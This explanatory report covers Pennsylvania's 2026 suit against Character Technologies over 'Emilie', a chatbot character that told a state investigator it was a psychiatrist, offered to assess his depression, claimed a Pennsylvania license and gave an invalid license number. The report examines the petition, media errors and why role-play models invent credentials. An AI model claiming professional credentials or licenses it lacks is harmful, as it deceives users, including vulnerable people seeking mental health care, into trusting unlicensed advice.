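# "Emilie", the Character.AI chatbot that told a Pennsylvania investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist

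## What is Character.AI, and who decides who may practice psychiatry in Pennsylvania?

Character.AI is a website and phone app where people chat with computer-generated characters, from Socrates to an English teacher. In spring 2026 an investigator for the state of Pennsylvania began a conversation there with "Emilie," a character that presented itself as a psychiatrist and claimed a Pennsylvania medical license. On May 1 the state sued the platform's owner, Character Technologies, for practicing medicine without a license. The state's account comes from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which began the suit. The investigator verified the petition's factual claims, but they are still one side's allegations.

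### The platform and its characters

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened the service to the public in 2022. The company is based in Redwood City, California. Karandeep Anand was chief executive in 2025. By October 2026 Colin Adams held the job, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company had just filed for bankruptcy but planned to keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In its court papers it called itself an AI "entertainment platform." The label matters because much of the dispute is over whether a person who talks with a doctor on such a platform is consulting someone or playing a game.

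A character is a chatbot persona with a name, a description and a style of talking, usually created by another user. *How Does Character.AI Work?*, by the software firm Serokell, describes how the maker presses "Create," types a name, attaches a picture and writes the greeting that opens every conversation. The maker can also add a backstory and aspirations. The quick version takes less than a minute and requires no programming or expertise in the character's supposed field, even if that field is surgery.

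The maker also chooses who can use the character. The privacy company DeleteMe describes three settings in its guide to the platform. Anyone can find and chat with a public character. An unlisted character doesn't appear in search results and can be opened only with a direct link, and a private one is available only to its maker. So if a stranger finds a character by searching, its maker has chosen to make it public.

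Users search for a word, pick a character from the results, and start typing to it. The investigator searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. Users can also exchange voice messages and hold calls, according to *Character.AI*, a guide by the Australian online safety regulator, eSafety. Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools, warns that characters retain information from recent chats and that the AI "stays in-character," which makes the conversation feel genuine.

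### What produces the replies

A large language model generates the replies of Character.AI's chatbots. Developers train this kind of program on a huge body of text, such as books, articles, code and social media posts, until it can predict what is likely to come next in a passage. In a conversation, the program uses the earlier messages as the passage and continues it by predicting a little text at a time.

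On Character.AI the model also works from whatever the maker entered about the character and from any "persona" that the person chatting has set up to describe themselves. Users' ratings of replies gradually shape a character too. The maker supplies a name, a greeting and perhaps a few paragraphs of background, and the company's system generates every reply after that. If a character names its medical school, the maker may have put the school in the backstory or the model may have generated it, and someone reading the chat can't tell which.

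State lawyers describe the system in the petition as the company's own model, but that description may need qualification. Adams told the bankruptcy court in a declaration that the company had saved money by adapting "open-weight" models, which other developers release for anyone to run and modify, instead of building its own from scratch. Bot Mutiny took this from reporting on the declaration by the news site 404 Media. The petition does not identify the model behind Emilie, so Emilie's replies could have come from a model that another company originally developed. Character Technologies would still have adapted it and offered it to users.

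### What it costs, and how many people use it

Anyone can use the basic version for free. A subscription, Character.AI+, costs $9.99 a month. According to the petition, it gives subscribers priority access and shorter delays, and lets them skip the waiting rooms that appear when the service is busy. Hwb also lists chat styles as a benefit. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. *Character AI pricing in 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, describes a virtual currency called Charms, which users spend on features that the free version no longer includes.

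Few users seem to pay. Bot Mutiny cites figures showing that subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month, or roughly 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 a month each. The state says Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users worldwide, a number it took from the company's engineering blog. DemandSage, a website that compiles business statistics, puts the peak audience at 28 million in mid-2024 and attributes about a fifth of the web traffic to the United States.

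Most of Character.AI's users belong to Generation Z or are younger, and about half are women, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The article also cites Anand's figure that users spend an average of 80 minutes a day chatting. In late 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with characters.

Nobody outside the company seems to have a good count of the characters. State lawyers wrote in the petition that users had created over 18 million, while the company's homepage was advertising more than 10 million, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An AI chatbot said it was licensed to practice psychiatry in Pennsylvania* (2026) noted. The larger figure is old and poorly sourced. The petition's footnote cites DemandSage, which credits another outlet, OMR. Quartz's *Multiple People and Bots Are Typing* had already published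 the figure in the autumn of 2023, when the platform was about a year old, so it was roughly two and a half years old when the state filed it with a court.

The two figures don't strictly conflict, since 18 million is more than 10 million. The homepage figure might cover only public characters, or it might be an outdated round number. The difference doesn't affect the suit. Either way, there are far too many characters for people to review one by one, and some have offered help with mental health for years. The characters Quartz picked out in 2023 included "a psychologist who can provide support."

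### Psychiatrists, psychologists and what a license certifies

A psychiatrist is a physician who has gone to medical school, trained for several more years in diagnosing and treating mental illness, and can prescribe drugs. A psychologist has usually earned a doctorate in psychology instead, and offers testing and talk therapy. Pennsylvania licenses psychologists through a different board and does not let them prescribe. People often confuse the two professions, but the difference determines which law applies in this case. Emilie's description was "Doctor of psychiatry," which is a claim to be a physician, so the suit is about the practice of medicine.

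A medical license is a government's permission to practice medicine within its borders. In Pennsylvania, as in other American states, an applicant must show a medical degree, a period of supervised training after it and passing scores on standard examinations. The doctor must then renew the license regularly, and the board that issued it can suspend it or take it away. Although a license doesn't guarantee good advice, it means that somebody checked the doctor's training and that patients can complain to the board.

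Pennsylvania licenses psychiatrists as medical doctors and has no separate license for psychiatry. Certification in the specialty comes from a private professional body. A medical license is valid only in the jurisdiction that issued it, so British registration alone does not allow a doctor in London to treat a patient in Pennsylvania.

The Pennsylvania Department of State runs a free online register where anyone can enter a name or license number to see whether a license exists and is current. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, also keeps a public register. Anyone who looks up a made-up number can therefore find out that it is false, but a person who is feeling low and has just found someone to talk to may not think to check.

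### Who enforces the rules

The Department of State in this case is a Pennsylvania agency, not the federal department that conducts foreign policy. It oversees professional licensing and elections, among other duties. Its head is the Secretary of the Commonwealth, a post Al Schmidt held throughout these events.

Within the Department, the State Board of Medicine licenses and disciplines medical doctors. The Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation, where the investigator who talked with Emilie worked, investigates possible violations of the licensing rules. The Department's lawyers take the cases to court. Three of them signed the petition and filed it on the Board's behalf in the Commonwealth Court, a Pennsylvania court that hears many of the cases to which the state government is a party.

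So several bodies help decide who may practice psychiatry. The legislature passed the Medical Practice Act, which allows only people with a license to practice medicine or claim to be authorized to practice it. The Board decides who gets a license. When someone without one appears to have violated the Act, the Board can ask a court to order them to stop, and the judges decide whether the law covers what happened.

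The Attorney General, Pennsylvania's chief law enforcement officer, can separately investigate businesses that deceive consumers under the Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law. A chatbot with a fake license could plausibly interest both the Attorney General and the licensing authorities. Only the licensing authorities sued over Emilie, and their suit rests only on the Medical Practice Act.

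### How the state came to look at chatbots

In his February 2026 budget address, Governor Josh Shapiro promised to investigate "companion bots" (chatbots built for personal conversation) that claimed to be licensed medical professionals. Later that month he announced three measures, described in his administration's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI*. One was guidance on using AI safely, aimed at children and their parents, older people and others the state considered vulnerable. Another was an agreement with Attorney General Dave Sunday to share complaints and refer cases to whichever office had the authority to act.

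The third led to the lawsuit. The Department of State set up a 12-member task force to determine whether companion bots were practicing licensed professions "under existing law," and how to respond if they were. By May its remit also covered licensed professionals who misuse such bots in their work, according to the Shapiro Administration's announcement of the suit.

Along with the task force, the state set up an online form at pa.gov/ReportABot, a telephone hotline and an email address for the public to report chatbots. The form's web page, the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, states that no AI chatbot holds a license to practice any health care profession in Pennsylvania. It invites reports from people who have had a bad experience themselves and from those who suspect that someone else is having one. Officials were worried that too few people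 can tell a chatbot's medical advice from a professional's, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State targets AI misinformation* (2026). In March the governor and the attorney general promoted the reporting site again at a Shapiro Administration roundtable in West Chester with parents, students and teachers.

Shapiro had also asked the legislature for laws requiring companies to verify users' ages and get parental consent, detect children's mentions of self-harm or violence and direct them to the authorities, periodically remind users that no human is on the other end, and keep bots from producing sexual or violent content featuring children. Lawmakers had passed none of these when the state sued. They might not have made much difference in Emilie's case, since even the most relevant proposal, the reminders, would not forbid a character to claim a license. The state was relying on a statute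 that legislators wrote with human impostors in mind.

In the Shapiro Administration's February announcement, Schmidt called it "illegal" for a chatbot to pose as a licensed professional and treat Pennsylvanians. That was the Department's reading of the law, and the suit against Character Technologies is the first the administration has brought to test it. The governor's office described the suit as the first enforcement action of its kind announced by a governor. The qualifier "by a governor" matters because Kentucky's attorney general had sued the same company earlier in 2026, on consumer protection and privacy grounds.

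White (2026) reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA, that all 12 members of the task force were Department employees and that the Department did not answer questions about their names or how it had picked them. The public sent in 18 complaints between February and early May, few for a state of 13 million people.

It is unclear whether one of those 18 led the investigator to Character.AI. A Department spokesperson told White that "the source of the complaint" was confidential, which suggests that there was one. Shapiro, however, told CNN that his administration had "challenged" the Department to use the technology and see what risks it posed. Both accounts can be true, since a tip might have named the platform and left the investigator to choose what to search for.

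## What did the investigator do, and what did Emilie tell him?

Lawyers for the Pennsylvania Department of State wrote the petition's account of the encounter, which takes up fourteen short paragraphs (16 to 29). The investigator signed a statement that the facts in those paragraphs are true, so they are close to a first-hand account. They leave out several things a reader would most like to know.

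### The account, the search and the choice of Emilie

The investigator was in Harrisburg when he opened a free account on the Character.AI website with his government email address. His location helps the state because it puts the conversation inside Pennsylvania, where the Medical Practice Act applies. The email address also helps because it ties the account to the Department, which should help Character Technologies find the chat in its records if it wants to dispute what Emilie wrote. He apparently didn't try to hide his employer from the company, although nothing in the petition suggests that anyone there noticed.

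He then created a character to use when talking with others, probably a persona describing himself rather than a second chatbot. The lawyers don't give its name or contents. This matters because the persona may have given the model information about him before he typed a word to Emilie. It could have described him as a depressed man in Pennsylvania who was looking for a doctor, or contained only a name.

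Next he searched for "psychiatry," got many results and picked Emilie. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The lawyers don't say why he chose it or whether he tried others first. The result is more worrying if Emilie was the first character he opened than if it was the twentieth.

The second half of the description casts the visitor as Emilie's patient. Makers use lines like this to attract users. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), who collected the text that users had written for 5.76 million Character.AI characters, explain in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that makers can add a tagline to help people find a character. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, compare the short description to a subtitle that appears beside the name in listings. The investigator may therefore have read that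 he was Emilie's patient before he opened the chat.

Emilie's greeting would normally have appeared before the investigator typed anything, but the state's lawyers don't reproduce it. It could have been a plain hello or a paragraph of fiction set in a consulting room, and the rest of the exchange would read rather differently depending on which it was.

### The conversation

The investigator told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. As far as the petition shows, he had not asked for a diagnosis or an appointment. The lawyers paraphrase this exchange, so it is unclear whether Emilie said he had depression or only that he might.

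He then asked if Emilie could complete the assessment to see whether medication could help with his depression. Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." In the state's account, the investigator, not Emilie, brought up medication.

Emilie also told him that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years, and was fully registered with the United Kingdom's General Medical Council, with a specialty in psychiatry. The lawyers write only that Emilie "stated" these things, so it is unclear whether he had asked about its credentials. They do mention a question for the next claim, but that difference in wording is only weak evidence that Emilie volunteered the British credentials.

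In the state's account, Emilie used the word "remit," which is more common in Britain than in the United States, before mentioning a London medical school. This weakly suggests that the maker had written a British character. But most makers write very little. In Lee and Joseph's sample of about three million characters, only 33% had a long description and 4% had a "definition," the field with room for a detailed biography. If Emilie was typical, the model had few instructions about Emilie's career and generated most of it.

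The investigator next asked whether Emilie had a license in Pennsylvania, his home state. "And yes… I actually am licensed in PA," it replied, adding that it "did a stint in Philadelphia for a while." Emilie made up the Philadelphia detail unprompted, since the question called only for a yes or no. The quotation in the petition starts with a lowercase "and," which suggests that the lawyers left out the beginning of the reply.

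Emilie then told him, "My PA license number is PS306189." The law firm Dechert, in a note on the case, describes the confirmation and the false number together as Emilie's response to the question about Pennsylvania. The state's lawyers write only that Emilie "further stated" the number, and don't mention a request for it. The investigator could have asked for the number in a separate message, or Emilie could have supplied it to back up its claim.

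Emilie made the claim at the center of the suit, that it was licensed in Pennsylvania, when the investigator asked directly. The claim was still false, and a careful patient would ask the same question, but his asking limits what we can infer about Emilie's other users. Someone who never brought up licenses may have been told only that Emilie was a doctor.

### Who could have checked the credentials

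A patient would have had trouble checking most of Emilie's story. Imperial College London could confirm whether it had awarded someone a medical degree, but it would need a full name, and the only name in the petition is "Emilie". The seven years of practice would be even harder to confirm, because the patient would have to piece them together from a registration date and past employers.

The General Medical Council's public register is the obvious place to check Emilie's claim of British registration. But as far as the lawyers report, Emilie gave no reference number, and a first name alone won't identify a doctor. The patient would have to ask the same chatbot for the details needed to check its claim.

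The lawyers don't say that anyone at the Department checked the British claims. A check was hardly necessary, since a computer program cannot have gone to medical school and the suit concerns only Pennsylvania. The lawyers also misspell Britain's General Medical Council as the General Medical "Counsel," but they are paraphrasing Emilie there, so the error could be theirs or the chatbot's.

For the Pennsylvania license, Emilie gave a number that anyone could have looked up in the state's online register. The Department keeps that register, and its lawyers wrote that PS306189 is not a valid number for practicing medicine and surgery in Pennsylvania.

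The Shapiro Administration called the license number "fake" when it announced the suit. In the suit itself, the lawyers said only that the number was not valid for practicing medicine. They did not say whether it exists on another kind of license.

### The wrong letters for a doctor

The first two letters of the number suggest another profession. The Department publishes monthly lists of the people and businesses its licensing boards have disciplined, with their license numbers. In the December 2025 list, the two people under the Board of Psychology had numbers beginning with PS, and two physicians under the Board of Medicine had numbers beginning with MD (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2025).

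The March 2026 list, also from the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026), has no psychology cases but includes eleven MD numbers under the Board of Medicine. An osteopathic physician, licensed by a separate board, has a number beginning with OS. Other people the Board of Medicine regulates have different letters, such as BH for behavior specialists. Neither list has a physician with a PS number.

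These examples include only two psychologists and aren't a published rule, but PS looks like the prefix for psychologists, and MD is clearly the usual one for medical doctors. Emilie called itself a doctor of psychiatry but seems to have given a number in the style of a psychologist's license. Even a real license from the Pennsylvania State Board of Psychology would not have allowed it to practice medicine.

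The rest of the number is believable at a glance, because two letters followed by six digits is a common pattern in both lists, for nurses as well as physicians. But the two psychologists' numbers end in L and are much lower, at 8202 and 6048 without their leading zeros. Someone who handles Pennsylvania licenses for a living might have noticed a problem, though a patient would have had no reason to, and may find a number in roughly the right format more reassuring than no number.

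### What 45,500 interactions means

The lawyers wrote in the petition that Emilie had received approximately 45,500 "user interactions" by April 17, 2026. They probably took the figure from Emilie's profile, since Character.AI displays an interaction count on each public character's profile. The figure is almost certainly not a count of people or patients.

The state's lawyers don't define "interactions." Kieserman and colleagues define them as the total number of messages all users have exchanged with a character, so one long conversation with Emilie adds dozens or hundreds to the count. If the average user exchanged 50 messages, 45,500 interactions would come from about 900 people. Lee and Joseph appear to have collected the same figure but describe it as a character's number of chats. In that case, the 45,500 could come from many more people, though anyone who started several chats would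 still be counted several times.

On either reading, at most 45,500 people had used Emilie by that date, and the true number is probably far lower. The count also doesn't measure how many of them were in Pennsylvania, how many asked about a license or how many thought they were talking to a real doctor. Some were surely playing a game. The total may include the investigator's own messages, depending on when he sent them.

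The figure is more useful for comparing Emilie's popularity with that of other characters. The median character in the dataset that Kieserman and colleagues assembled between April and August 2025 had 733 interactions, and Emilie had about 62 times as many. Emilie also had more than twice the median of about 20,000 for a set of characters that the company had listed in its site directory. But the median for the 1,468 most popular English-language characters in the study was 28.8 million interactions, more than 600 times Emilie's count.

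These comparisons are rough because the counts only go up and the researchers collected theirs months before the state recorded Emilie's. It is also unknown when Emilie was created, and a character that reached 45,500 in three months would be much more popular than one that took three years. Still, the count shows that Emilie had a modest audience besides the investigator.

### What the petition leaves out

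The largest gap is the chat transcript, since the lawyers attached neither a copy nor screenshots to the petition. They quote 36 words of Emilie's replies and none of the investigator's messages, so his questions are known only in paraphrase. His exact wording matters because the program continues whatever text it receives. For example, "You're licensed in Pennsylvania, right?" would make a yes more likely than "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" would.

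Readers also can't see what Emilie wrote between the quoted lines, so they can't tell whether it urged him to see a doctor in person, asked if he was thinking of harming himself, or admitted that it was a computer program. The account ends with the license number, and the lawyers don't say whether the assessment Emilie offered took place.

The fourteen paragraphs don't give the date or length of the conversation. The only date in them is April 17, for the interaction count. Someone at the Department was presumably looking at Emilie's page that day, but the chat could have happened at any time before the filing on May 1.

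The state's lawyers also don't say who created Emilie. Dechert calls it "user-created," which is likely, since most of the platform's characters are, but the lawyers never say so. The investigator could probably see the creator's username as he typed, because the site displayed creators' usernames on both the chat screen and the character's profile, at least in the version Kieserman and colleagues studied in 2025. It is unclear why the state left the username out. It is suing only the company, so its lawyers may have seen no need to bring in anyone else.

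The plaintiff's lawyers don't mention a disclaimer, but a notice that Emilie was fictional, or that users shouldn't rely on it for medical advice, could have been on the screen throughout. Their silence isn't evidence that there was none, because a plaintiff has little reason to volunteer a fact that might help the company, and the company can raise it in reply.

### What the investigator's signature adds

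The investigator signed a one-page verification, attached to the petition, on May 1, the day of the filing. He stated that he had reviewed the petition and that its factual allegations were true to the best of his "knowledge, information, and belief." The statement was subject to the state's penalties for unsworn falsification to authorities, so he could be prosecuted for a deliberate lie.

Verifications like this are routine in Pennsylvania civil cases, but this one carries some weight because the investigator who signed it had the conversation himself and knows firsthand whether Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania license.

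His signature supports some facts in the petition better than others. He knows directly what he typed and what appeared on his screen, but his knowledge of how many characters the platform hosts is second-hand, which the phrase "information, and belief" covers. He also noted that the lawyers had supplied the "language and style" of the allegations, so the choice of "mentioned" for depression and "stated" for the British credentials may be theirs. The words inside quotation marks should be Emilie's own, and Character Technologies could check them against its copy of the chat, if it kept one.

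## Did Emilie offer to prescribe medication for depression?

No, or at least the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition doesn't allege it. Emilie asked the investigator whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if Emilie could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication could help, and it said it could do so. The petition doesn't mention a drug, a dose or a prescription, or use the word "prescribe". Many people who followed the case probably believe otherwise, because several news outlets reported that Emilie claimed it could prescribe.

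### How an assessment became a prescription

Emilie answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." The answer doesn't specify what Emilie could do, so its meaning depends on the question. A report that changes the question therefore alters Emilie's claim, even if it quotes the answer exactly.

Stempel's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026), a Reuters report that newspapers and trade sites reprinted, said the investigator had asked Emilie if it could prescribe medication, and then quoted the actual answer. City & State PA's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) omitted the question and reported that, according to the lawsuit, Emilie "said she could prescribe medication." Gadget Review's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI for AI Chatbots Playing Doctor* reported that Emilie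 "confidently" described prescribing as within its remit.

The error doesn't seem to have started with the state. The Shapiro Administration's announcement of the suit didn't mention medication, so reporters must have taken the subject from the petition or from one another. They may have used "prescribe" to shorten the lawyers' clumsy sentence about completing an assessment to see if medication could help. It's unclear whether the later writers copied Reuters or shortened the sentence the same way independently.

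The investigator's question left open whether an assessment would lead to medication, since a doctor can decide against it after assessing a patient. Still, the psychiatrist who assesses whether a patient needs an antidepressant is often the one who prescribes it, so a patient who heard "I could" might expect a prescription to follow. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* is more accurate than Reuters because it at least mentions the assessment, reporting that the investigator asked about one "to prescribe antidepressants."

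"Technically" is also the kind of word that comes before a "but," and the lawyers quote nothing after "Doctor."

Other writers described the exchange as treatment. According to Entrepreneur's *A Chatbot Claimed to Be a Licensed Psychiatrist*, Emilie "offered treatment for depression," but in the petition it offered only an assessment, which comes before treatment and may not lead to any. El-Yaouti (2026), in *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI, Alleging Chatbot Posed as Licensed Healthcare Professional*, wrote that Emilie had replied that medication could help. In the petition, Emilie claimed only that it could assess whether medication would help.

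Several accounts described the exchange accurately. Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), an NPR report, describes the investigator asking whether Emilie could assess if medication might help. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published a commentary with nearly the same wording. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, wrote that Emilie had claimed it could perform a depression assessment. MedCity News' *Pennsylvania Sues Chatbot Over Claims It Impersonates Doctors* was less precise, reporting that the chatbot "discussed medication," which is true but omits that the investigator raised the subject and Emilie only answered him.

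Even "offered" needs some care, because when Emilie asked the investigator if he wanted to book an assessment, it could have meant with itself or with somebody else. His next question suggests he wasn't sure which. So it is fair to say that Emilie offered to book an assessment and, when asked, claimed it could carry one out.

A pharmacy wouldn't fill a chatbot's prescription, so a user who asked Emilie for pills would probably not have gotten any. But an assessment could do harm even without a prescription. Emilie could have told a severely depressed person that they didn't need medication, or told someone already taking it to stop, and the person could have acted on that the same day. The state doesn't allege that Emilie did either.

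### The governor's version

Governor Josh Shapiro gave a more alarming account in a May 5 interview on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026). He said that "within just a few minutes" the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice," and that it ultimately gave a bogus ID number as its authority for doing so. He called its information "really dangerous."

Parts of Shapiro's account match the petition. The number was not a valid medical license number, and the investigator used his official email address. Shapiro spoke of "investigators," but the lawyers describe only one. His "few minutes" is plausible because the exchange is short, but the lawyers give no times. He may have heard that detail from the Department.

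Dangerous information is harder to find in Emilie's replies. As far as the petition shows, the only thing Emilie told the investigator about his health was that depression was a possibility. A real doctor told of the same symptoms would have considered depression too.

Shapiro also talked a great deal about children. He said "preying on" three times, always about children or kids, and cited a figure that about 30 percent of teenagers use this type of chatbot. But the investigator was an adult state employee, and the word "child" never appears in the petition. The state's lawyers don't give the age of anyone else who used Emilie. The company's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s should have kept out any child who gave their true age. Some children will have lied about their age, but the lawyers don't argue that in the petition.

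Shapiro's words better fit Kentucky's lawsuit, which accuses Character Technologies of preying on minors and leading them to harm themselves, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley (2026). Shapiro had been pressing Pennsylvania's legislature since February for chatbot rules to protect children, and the interview let him make that argument to a national audience. Children's safety on the platform is a serious subject, but Emilie's conversation with the investigator is poor evidence about it.

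Tapper asked whether Shapiro knew of any Pennsylvanians who had been harmed by relying on the chatbot. Shapiro talked about the investigation instead. Tapper then suggested that the state had no evidence of harm and was acting to prevent it, and Shapiro replied, "No, that's not correct." He said his task force had received complaints from parents and others but didn't describe an injury to anyone.

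Those complaints may describe real harm, but none of them is in the petition, so Tapper described the lawsuit correctly. Shapiro could have agreed with him, because the Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

The governor's office reprinted his remarks the next day in *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, adding that the risks were to Pennsylvanians, "particularly children." His written statement about the suit had been more careful. He objected there to companies' AI tools misleading people into thinking that a licensed professional is advising them. That objection is about what users believe, and it applies whether the advice is good or bad.

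### Is suggesting depression "medical advice"?

Emilie connected the investigator's symptoms to depression and suggested a next step, which is much of what a doctor does at a first appointment. Its page had already described Emilie as a doctor and the user as its patient. If a nurse told a friend who felt sad, empty and tired all the time that it sounded like depression and he should get it assessed, most people would say she had given him medical advice, and Emilie did roughly the same.

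On the other hand, Emilie hadn't recommended any treatment. Few people would call it medical advice if a clinic's receptionist asked whether a caller wanted to book an assessment, or if a leaflet in the waiting room listed the same symptoms under the heading "Depression." Doctors also use assessments to avoid giving advice too early. The lawyers' word for what Emilie did, "mentioned," may mean only that it asked a passing question.

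The Associated Press raised a different doubt in a report the Altoona Mirror ran as *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot firm* (2026), asking whether artificial intelligence can practice medicine at all, "as opposed to regurgitating material on the internet." A court's answer wouldn't settle whether a chatbot can give advice in the everyday sense. Patients call what human doctors say advice, even though doctors also learned the symptoms of depression from things other people wrote.

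In ordinary speech, then, what Emilie gave can reasonably be called "medical advice", though there was very little of it and "dispensing" makes it sound like more. It's hard to call the information "really dangerous", because getting an assessment is sensible for someone with those symptoms, but there was a danger that he might have accepted one from Emilie.

The state's lawyers didn't need to settle any of this, because their petition relies mainly on Emilie's title and its claim to a license. It never uses the word "advice". *When AI plays doctor* (Basile, 2026) quotes a commentator, Seann Malloy, who thinks the real issue is whether patients wrongly believe they are in contact with a licensed professional. Malloy's view is closer to the petition than Shapiro's interview was.

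### One conversation and one character

The petition documents one conversation, between Emilie and a state investigator. Axios' *Shapiro sues AI chatbot over medical advice* (2026) reported that Emilie "told users" about its medical degree and Pennsylvania license. El-Yaouti wrote of medical advice "to users," and Entrepreneur called the investigator a "Pennsylvania patient" before revealing who he was. Emilie may well have told other users that it was a doctor, but nobody has published any such chats, and users outside Pennsylvania would have had little reason to ask about a license there.

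The state has made a broader claim about other characters. The Shapiro Administration announced that the investigation had found "characters" that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. It reported only "one instance" of a chatbot claiming a Pennsylvania license and giving an invalid number. The lawyers write in the petition that some characters "purport to be health care professionals," but they name only Emilie and quote no other character. A character can also pose as a doctor without claiming a license.

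The Next Web's *A chatbot told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist* described Emilie's answer about medication fairly, but also reported that investigators had found multiple characters offering diagnostic assessments and discussing medication options and treatment plans. None of that is in the petition, which contains evidence about only one Character.AI character. The state may have more transcripts than it has released, and the general claim is easy to believe. A month later, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five other websites had also supplied false Pennsylvania license numbers.

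Some reports also changed Emilie's profession. *Pennsylvania suing Character AI, claiming chatbot posed as a medical professional*, a CBS story run by WWAY, called it a "psychology specialist," as did El-Yaouti. LegalReader's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI, Claims Chabots Posed as Licensed Medical Professionals* (2026) called it a psychologist. On CNN, Shapiro said "psychology or psychiatry." The lawyers refer only to psychiatry because they argue that Emilie posed as a physician. A reader who believed both errors would think Emilie was a psychologist who offered to prescribe medication, which Pennsylvania psychologists can't do.

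### Who sued, and when

The Commonwealth Court stamped the petition at 3:16 p.m. on Friday, May 1, 2026, and the governor announced the suit the following Tuesday, May 5. The Associated Press gave the correct filing date, but NPR gave Tuesday. The mistake was easy to make because the state's announcement began with "Today" and didn't include the filing date.

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania is suing through the Department of State and its State Board of Medicine. Neither Attorney General Dave Sunday nor Governor Shapiro is a party, and Sunday's office didn't sign the petition. Readers might assume Sunday brought the case because Kentucky's attorney general brought the one there, Sunday had appeared with Shapiro at the March roundtable on AI, and City & State PA quoted him at length on chatbots and children in its story about the suit. Entrepreneur credited the filing to Shapiro personally,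 which is common shorthand for a governor's administration.

Nor is Emilie, despite headlines about the state suing a "chatbot" in Axios and MedCity News. The only respondent is Character Technologies.

The Shapiro Administration and City & State PA both reported that the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the conduct while the case was being decided. The state's lawyers don't ask for one in the petition. They ask the court to order the company to "cease and desist" from the unlawful practice of medicine, and would normally have to request a preliminary injunction in a separate filing.

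## Why would a chatbot make up a medical license?

A chatbot makes up a license because it works by continuing a text, and in a text about a psychiatrist and her patient, the psychiatrist normally has a license. No step in that process checks a register of licensed doctors. Emilie's settings and the company's instructions to its model aren't public, so any explanation of Emilie's replies is an inference from how such systems generally work.

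### How "Doctor of psychiatry" leads to "yes"

Before each reply, the platform's software combines the character's settings, the user's persona and the conversation so far into one long text, called a prompt. The software can also add the type of chat and pinned memories, according to a post by James Groeneveld, a Character.AI engineer, about the company's prompt-building tools.

Emilie's public description may not have been in the prompt. On JanitorAI, a similar service, bots don't use the public biography, according to its help page *The Basics*. If Character.AI treated Emilie's description the same way, the model must have picked up the role from the greeting, a longer description or the chat. This would have made little difference by the time the license came up, because Emilie's earlier replies were also in the prompt.

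The replies make sense if they came in the order given by the Pennsylvania Department of State's lawyers. The investigator described a low mood, and doctors in stories and transcripts often respond to that by mentioning depression and proposing an assessment. Emilie then claimed it could do the assessment itself. That claim was added to the prompt, followed by the British credentials it claimed. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, the model was continuing a conversation between a fully registered psychiatrist and someone she had offered to assess.

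When a user asks a chatbot playing a psychiatrist whether she is licensed, "yes" is the likely next line, because a psychiatrist who gets that question from a patient in a novel, script or clinic website nearly always has a license. "No" would turn the scene into a story about an impostor, and "I'm a computer program" would end it. The stint in Philadelphia explains how a doctor with a London career could also have a Pennsylvania license.

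By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that Qwen, a general-purpose assistant, interpreted roles as jobs for an AI by default. Given a role involving nutrition, it began by saying that it was not a licensed healthcare professional. When researchers steered the model away from this default, it often described a human life instead, in one case with years of wandering through Chicago, New York and Berlin.

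Companies that run character services deliberately train their models to stay in character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators mildly challenged the characters, tagged replies that violated the character's description and wrote better ones. Violations fell from 26.6% of replies in an early version to 5.8% in a later one. Meta also worked to reduce "false refusals," in which a model turns down a harmless request. If a psychiatrist character had answered "I'm a program and have no license," the reply might have counted as both a violation and a false refusal.

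Character Technologies may have trained its model differently. But AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Character Technologies' own Kaiju models as designed for engaging conversation. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) says that AI character platforms often tune their models to keep a consistent persona. Even Anthropic, which sells a general assistant, publishes advice for developers on keeping its model Claude in character.

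### Where the number comes from

A character on Kindroid, a companion app, also supplied a false Pennsylvania license number. Kindroid told White that when a user asks a physician character for its license number, "the model produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role," much as it would invent a patient's history. The company added that the model cannot look anything up in the state's register. Kindroid had an interest in making the number sound like harmless fiction, but research on language models supports its technical account.

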